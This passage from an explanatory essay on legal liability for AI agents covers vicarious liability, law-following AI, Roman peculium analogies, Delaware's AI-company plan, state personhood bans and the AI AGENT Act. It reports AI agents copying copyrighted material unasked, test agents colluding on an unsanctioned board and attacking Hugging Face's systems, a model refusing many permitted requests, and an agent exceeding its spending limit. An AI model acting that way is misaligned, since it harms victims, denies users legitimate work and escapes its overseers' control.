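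Courts could also consider different evidence. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for the copying, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang would have the court examine the goal the system was pursuing, what it predicted would happen, and its safeguards. These would stand in for intent, foresight and care, and help the court trace blame to the people who built, adapted, deployed or used the system.

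The same approach could help the policyholder. If the agent's log showed only a 60% chance that its answer was right, she could argue that someone should have made the software refer such questions to a person.

Under these changes, a careful company would still pay nothing for its agent's rare errors. Suppose that, despite good management, the agent would cause policyholders $300,000 of losses a year, and the 50 handlers together would cause the same amount. The insurer would have to pay for the handlers' careless mistakes but not for the agent's, which would give the agent a cost advantage of $300,000 a year.

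### Treating agents as employees for liability only

A statute could remove this advantage by making a business answer for an AI system's work as if an employee had done it in the same way. In England, such a change would probably need legislation. In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's own acts, because the system is not a legal person.

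The idea does fairly well on Diamantis's criteria. It compensates people for careless mistakes whether a person or a program made them, and it uses a doctrine that courts already know. It also gives the insurer a reason to use explainable software. The insurer would owe nothing if a careful handler would have given the same answer, so it could win the case with a readable record of the information behind the answer. A rule that made the insurer pay for every error would not provide that incentive.

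The statute would have to say who the employer is, because the employed-algorithm test described earlier is based on control and benefit, which can point to both the insurer and the developer. A simpler rule would make the deployer, here the insurer, liable to outsiders and leave it to recover the money from the developer. The policyholder would know whom to sue, and the insurer would have a strong reason to negotiate a better contract with the developer.

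Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, argue that liability rules for algorithms should vary with the type of machine behavior. Treating an AI system as an employee suits a claims agent, which has an assigned job that people also do. It would not help much if hundreds of companies' trading agents reacted to one another and crashed a market, because there might be no careless agent among them.

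### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents and requiring developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes work such as government. An agent would become a "legal actor", so the law could attribute actions to it and judge whether they broke a duty. It would not need any rights. The law already separates rights from duties for small children, who have many rights but few duties.

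Suppose a claims manager tells the agent to cite the water-damage exclusion whenever a policyholder seems unlikely to complain. A law-following agent would recognize this as fraud and refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues think that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so, even though we blame the stabber and not the knife.

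They also think software can meet legal tests of intention. In their view, an intention is largely a plan or disposition to take actions that further a goal, and an expert could test whether an agent has one.

A refusal prevents harm but doesn't compensate anyone. An agent that breaks its duty has no money to pay damages, so the policyholder still needs a claim against the insurer or the developer. O'Keefe and colleagues want humans to remain liable and present their proposal as an addition to employer-style liability. The proposal is most useful where liability is weak. Immunity rules often protect governments and their officials from paying damages, so a benefits agent that refuses to apply an unlawful rule may protect applicants better than a lawsuit would.

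In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) compares the proposed status with Spanish entities that lack legal personality. For example, an undivided inheritance can owe tax although it is not a legal person. But the heirs can pay that tax, just as law-following AI needs a human or company behind the agent.

Building such agents is harder than defining them. O'Keefe and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules already required its models to comply with applicable laws in 2025. The next year, OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a follow-up investigation by METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. OpenAI was still testing these models, so they may not show how its finished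 products behave. But a regulator could not treat a developer's written rules as proof that an agent follows the law.

An agent can also be too cautious. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. It refused 85% to 99% of prohibited requests, but also 15% to 29% of permitted ones. If the insurer's agent wrongly refused to process 5% of its claims, the ten handlers would have to decide 1,200 more claims a year themselves.

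### The Roman peculium

If an AI system were a legal person, it could own money and pay damages itself. Scholars who discuss this idea often cite Roman law. An enslaved person in Rome was not a legal person but could run a business with a *peculium*, a fund that legally belonged to the master. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the master owed the full amount if the enslaved person made a contract on the master's direct orders, but no more than the fund was worth if the contract was only part of managing the fund.

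Suppose an enslaved trader with a fund of 10,000 sesterces bought 15,000 sesterces' worth of grain on credit. The seller could recover all 15,000 from the master if the master had ordered the purchase, but at most 10,000 if the trader had decided on it alone. In that case, the master could first deduct from the fund anything the trader owed him, so a debt of 4,000 would leave 6,000 for the seller.

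The comparison shows that a legal system can give a business manager a separate fund, and cap the owner's risk, without giving the manager any rights. A modern version could attach a fund to the insurer's agent. The insurer would pay in full for settlements it had ordered, but only up to the value of the fund for settlements the agent chose on its own.

That would be a bad bargain for policyholders, who usually can't tell which kind of settlement they have accepted. The peculium also dealt with contracts rather than injuries. If an enslaved person damaged someone's property, the master had to pay or hand over the enslaved person to the victim, but handing over a copy of the insurer's software would not compensate anybody.

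Many people reject the comparison on moral grounds. Enslaved people were human beings whom the law wrongly denied rights, and the peculium let their masters profit from their work at limited risk. O'Keefe and colleagues mention slavery because it is the main historical example of duties without rights, but refuse to use it as a model. They quote another scholar's view that American slave codes should remain "buried in the ashes of history". They also doubt whether a society could withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely once the agents became important to its economy.

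The incentives also differ. Some enslaved people could use their fund to buy their freedom, so they had a powerful reason to manage it well. The insurer's agent has no comparable reason to protect a fund.

### Electronic persons in Europe

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. The same resolution suggested compulsory insurance and compensation funds.

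The EU's Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups, objected that the new status would create moral hazard, because manufacturers and owners would be less careful if a robot bore the liability. In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea. The Commission never proposed the status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

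The insurance suggestion was more practical. Most US states require car owners to have liability insurance without making cars legal persons. A legislature could likewise require companies that deploy AI agents to carry insurance, which would provide money for victims without capping the company's liability. Companies might have trouble buying this insurance while insurers are adding AI exclusions to their policies.

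### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Making an AI system the manager of a company could have much the same effect as making the system a legal person. Delaware, where more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, has a plan to let AI agents legally manage companies. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) introduces the plan with the example of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna sets the shop's prices, manages its stock and hires its employees.

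Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay have proposed a new legal form called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would direct the company's affairs, and the company could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Nay co-wrote the five-factor test for AI intentions and is now chief executive of Norm Ai.

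The 2026 commentary in Fortune makes the best argument for legal personality, which is that a legal form would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". At present, the policyholder may face an insurer, a developer and an integrator that all blame one another. If a single company ran the agent and had money set aside, she could sue that company and leave the others to argue about their shares of the damages.

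The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would allow these companies only in a supervised trial. Each would have another company as its sole owner. The owner would have to prove that both companies had adequate capital, report harmful incidents, open its records to state auditors and be able to shut the agent down. The owner would not be immune from civil damages, and criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply to it.

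The companies also could not do any banking and would have to tell customers that they were part of a test, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. The test would end after 30 months unless lawmakers extended it.

The main objection to any such company is that it could shield its owner from liability. Suppose a law let the insurer put its agent in a company with $500,000 and owe nothing beyond that. A faulty update then gives 50 policyholders the wrong deadline, and each loses $40,000. Their losses total $2 million, but the company has only $500,000 to pay them, so each receives $10,000.

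The insurer would also deploy the agent no matter how much harm it caused. Even if the insurer lost the whole $500,000 every year, the agent would cost it $1.9 million a year, compared with about $4.1 million for the handlers and their mistakes. The risk of losing the company's capital could change the insurer's decision only if that capital exceeded $2,729,500. Whether Delaware's plan would protect victims therefore depends heavily on how much capital counts as adequate and on when victims can also collect from the owner.

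Poorly funded subsidiaries already offer a similar shield, but their human managers are personally liable if they carelessly injure someone. If an AI agent is the manager, the victim has no manager to sue. Fining the AI company would not deter the software, because the money comes from the owner.

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor on October 26 for documents about the plan, as TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported. Comer argues that the plan would help owners escape responsibility for reckless or harmful acts by AI, according to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), a summary of reporting by Ars Technica.

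The plan could also make contracts harder to enforce against AI companies. According to *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, by The Innovation Attorney, an agent's contract would bind the company only if the agent's compliance system could prove the agent had acted within its authority. An AI company might therefore be able to refuse the $90,000 settlement that bound the insurer in the earlier example. Norm Ai helped draft the bill and sells compliance software, so it could profit from this requirement.

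Quinn reports that the bill would exempt many company-submitted records from Delaware's freedom of information law, which could make the trial less useful by limiting what people can learn from it. The bill was still a draft in November 2026, and no legislator had introduced it.

### State laws against AI personhood

Other states have instead banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a summary of a report on these laws, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. It lists religious belief, child safety and human accountability among the legislators' motives.

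Oklahoma's House passed its version by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Missouri's *HB 1746* would also declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying.

A ban on personhood stops a company from arguing that its AI system is a separate person that should pay, but no US court has accepted that argument. A ban also doesn't help the policyholder prove that the insurer was careless. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a bill by Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel that would go further by stopping people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability. Prosecutors might still have to find a human with a guilty mind.

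The bans may not stop a Delaware company managed by an AI system from doing business in these states either, because the company would be the legal person, not the AI system. Missouri's bill excludes AI systems from its definition of a person but includes entities that state law already recognizes, so a court would have to decide how to treat a company with no human manager.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that Delaware's plan would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation. They recommend that humans keep control of AI systems, that each system be registered, and that a court be able to read the reasons for its decisions. They also point out that advanced AI increasingly works in swarms, which makes it hard to say where one "person" ends and another begins. For example, if AI agents were legal persons, it might have been unclear whether Hugging Face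 had one defendant to sue or 700.

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* argues that the bans are premature because experts disagree about whether AI could become conscious and a statute can't settle the question. It also mentions scholars who think AI agents may need some legal personality to have a reason to behave safely, and the worry that agents would use it to accumulate resources and power. But lawmakers who only want to keep companies responsible can do so without taking a position on consciousness, by stating in law that a company remains liable for its AI system whatever the system's legal status.

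### Taxing AI systems as persons

*Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) proposes making each AI system, such as ChatGPT, a separate legal person so that taxes can be used to discourage harm. The law would either require owners to put each system in its own company or give them a tax incentive to do so. The tax rate on the system's income would then depend on how much harm it caused.

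Taxing an AI system separately from its developer has a practical advantage, since most large developers also earn money from other businesses. Avi-Yonah told Michigan Law that raising the general corporate tax would affect activities unrelated to AI. He also said large technology companies are very good at avoiding that tax, for example by moving profits abroad.

His own proposal would have to prevent the same trick. Suppose the insurer's developer puts the agent in a separate company that receives the $1.2 million fee. If that company pays its parent $1.1 million for computing power and the use of the model, it has only $100,000 of profit. Doubling its tax rate from 21% to 42% because the agent had caused harm would cost the company an extra $21,000, about half of one policyholder's loss. Because that money would go to the government, a tax on harm could add to a liability rule but would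 not compensate the victims.

### The AI AGENT Act

To apply any of these rules, a court needs to know what an agent had permission to do and what it did. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on July 21, 2026, would require this information for agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. The Regulatory Review explains that the user's authorization would have to be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. Companies that provide agents would register with the FTC.

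Under the June draft, as summarized by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), agents would also have to keep real-time records of their actions and give them to the user. An agent would need the user's specific, revocable consent to pass its authority to another agent. It would also have to follow the user's directions and act as carefully as an ordinarily prudent person. These duties resemble those of a human agent, though the bill does not make the software a legal person.

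Suppose a homeowner lets an agent spend up to $500 on a roof inspection, and it orders a $5,000 repair. The records would help a court under any of the four options:

- **Tool treatment.** They show whether the provider let the software exceed the limit.
- **Employee treatment.** They show whether ordering repairs was part of the agent's job.
- **Duties on the AI system.** They show whether the agent disregarded an instruction that it had received.
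- **Legal personality.** They identify the registered agent whose assets should pay.

The act would not decide who pays the $5,000. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide the loss among the consumer, the seller, the platform and the provider when an agent acts without authorization. The bill was sent to the Senate Commerce Committee and, like the others, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

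It also would not cover the insurer's claims agent, which works for a business. Lawmakers could extend the record-keeping rules to such agents, but they would need to change the provision in the June draft that let users tell an agent to delete its records. That provision makes sense for a shopper who wants privacy, but it would let the insurer erase the conversation about the deadline before the policyholder found out that the answer was wrong. A rule for businesses should require them to keep the records for as long as an injured person can sue, and give that person a right to see them.
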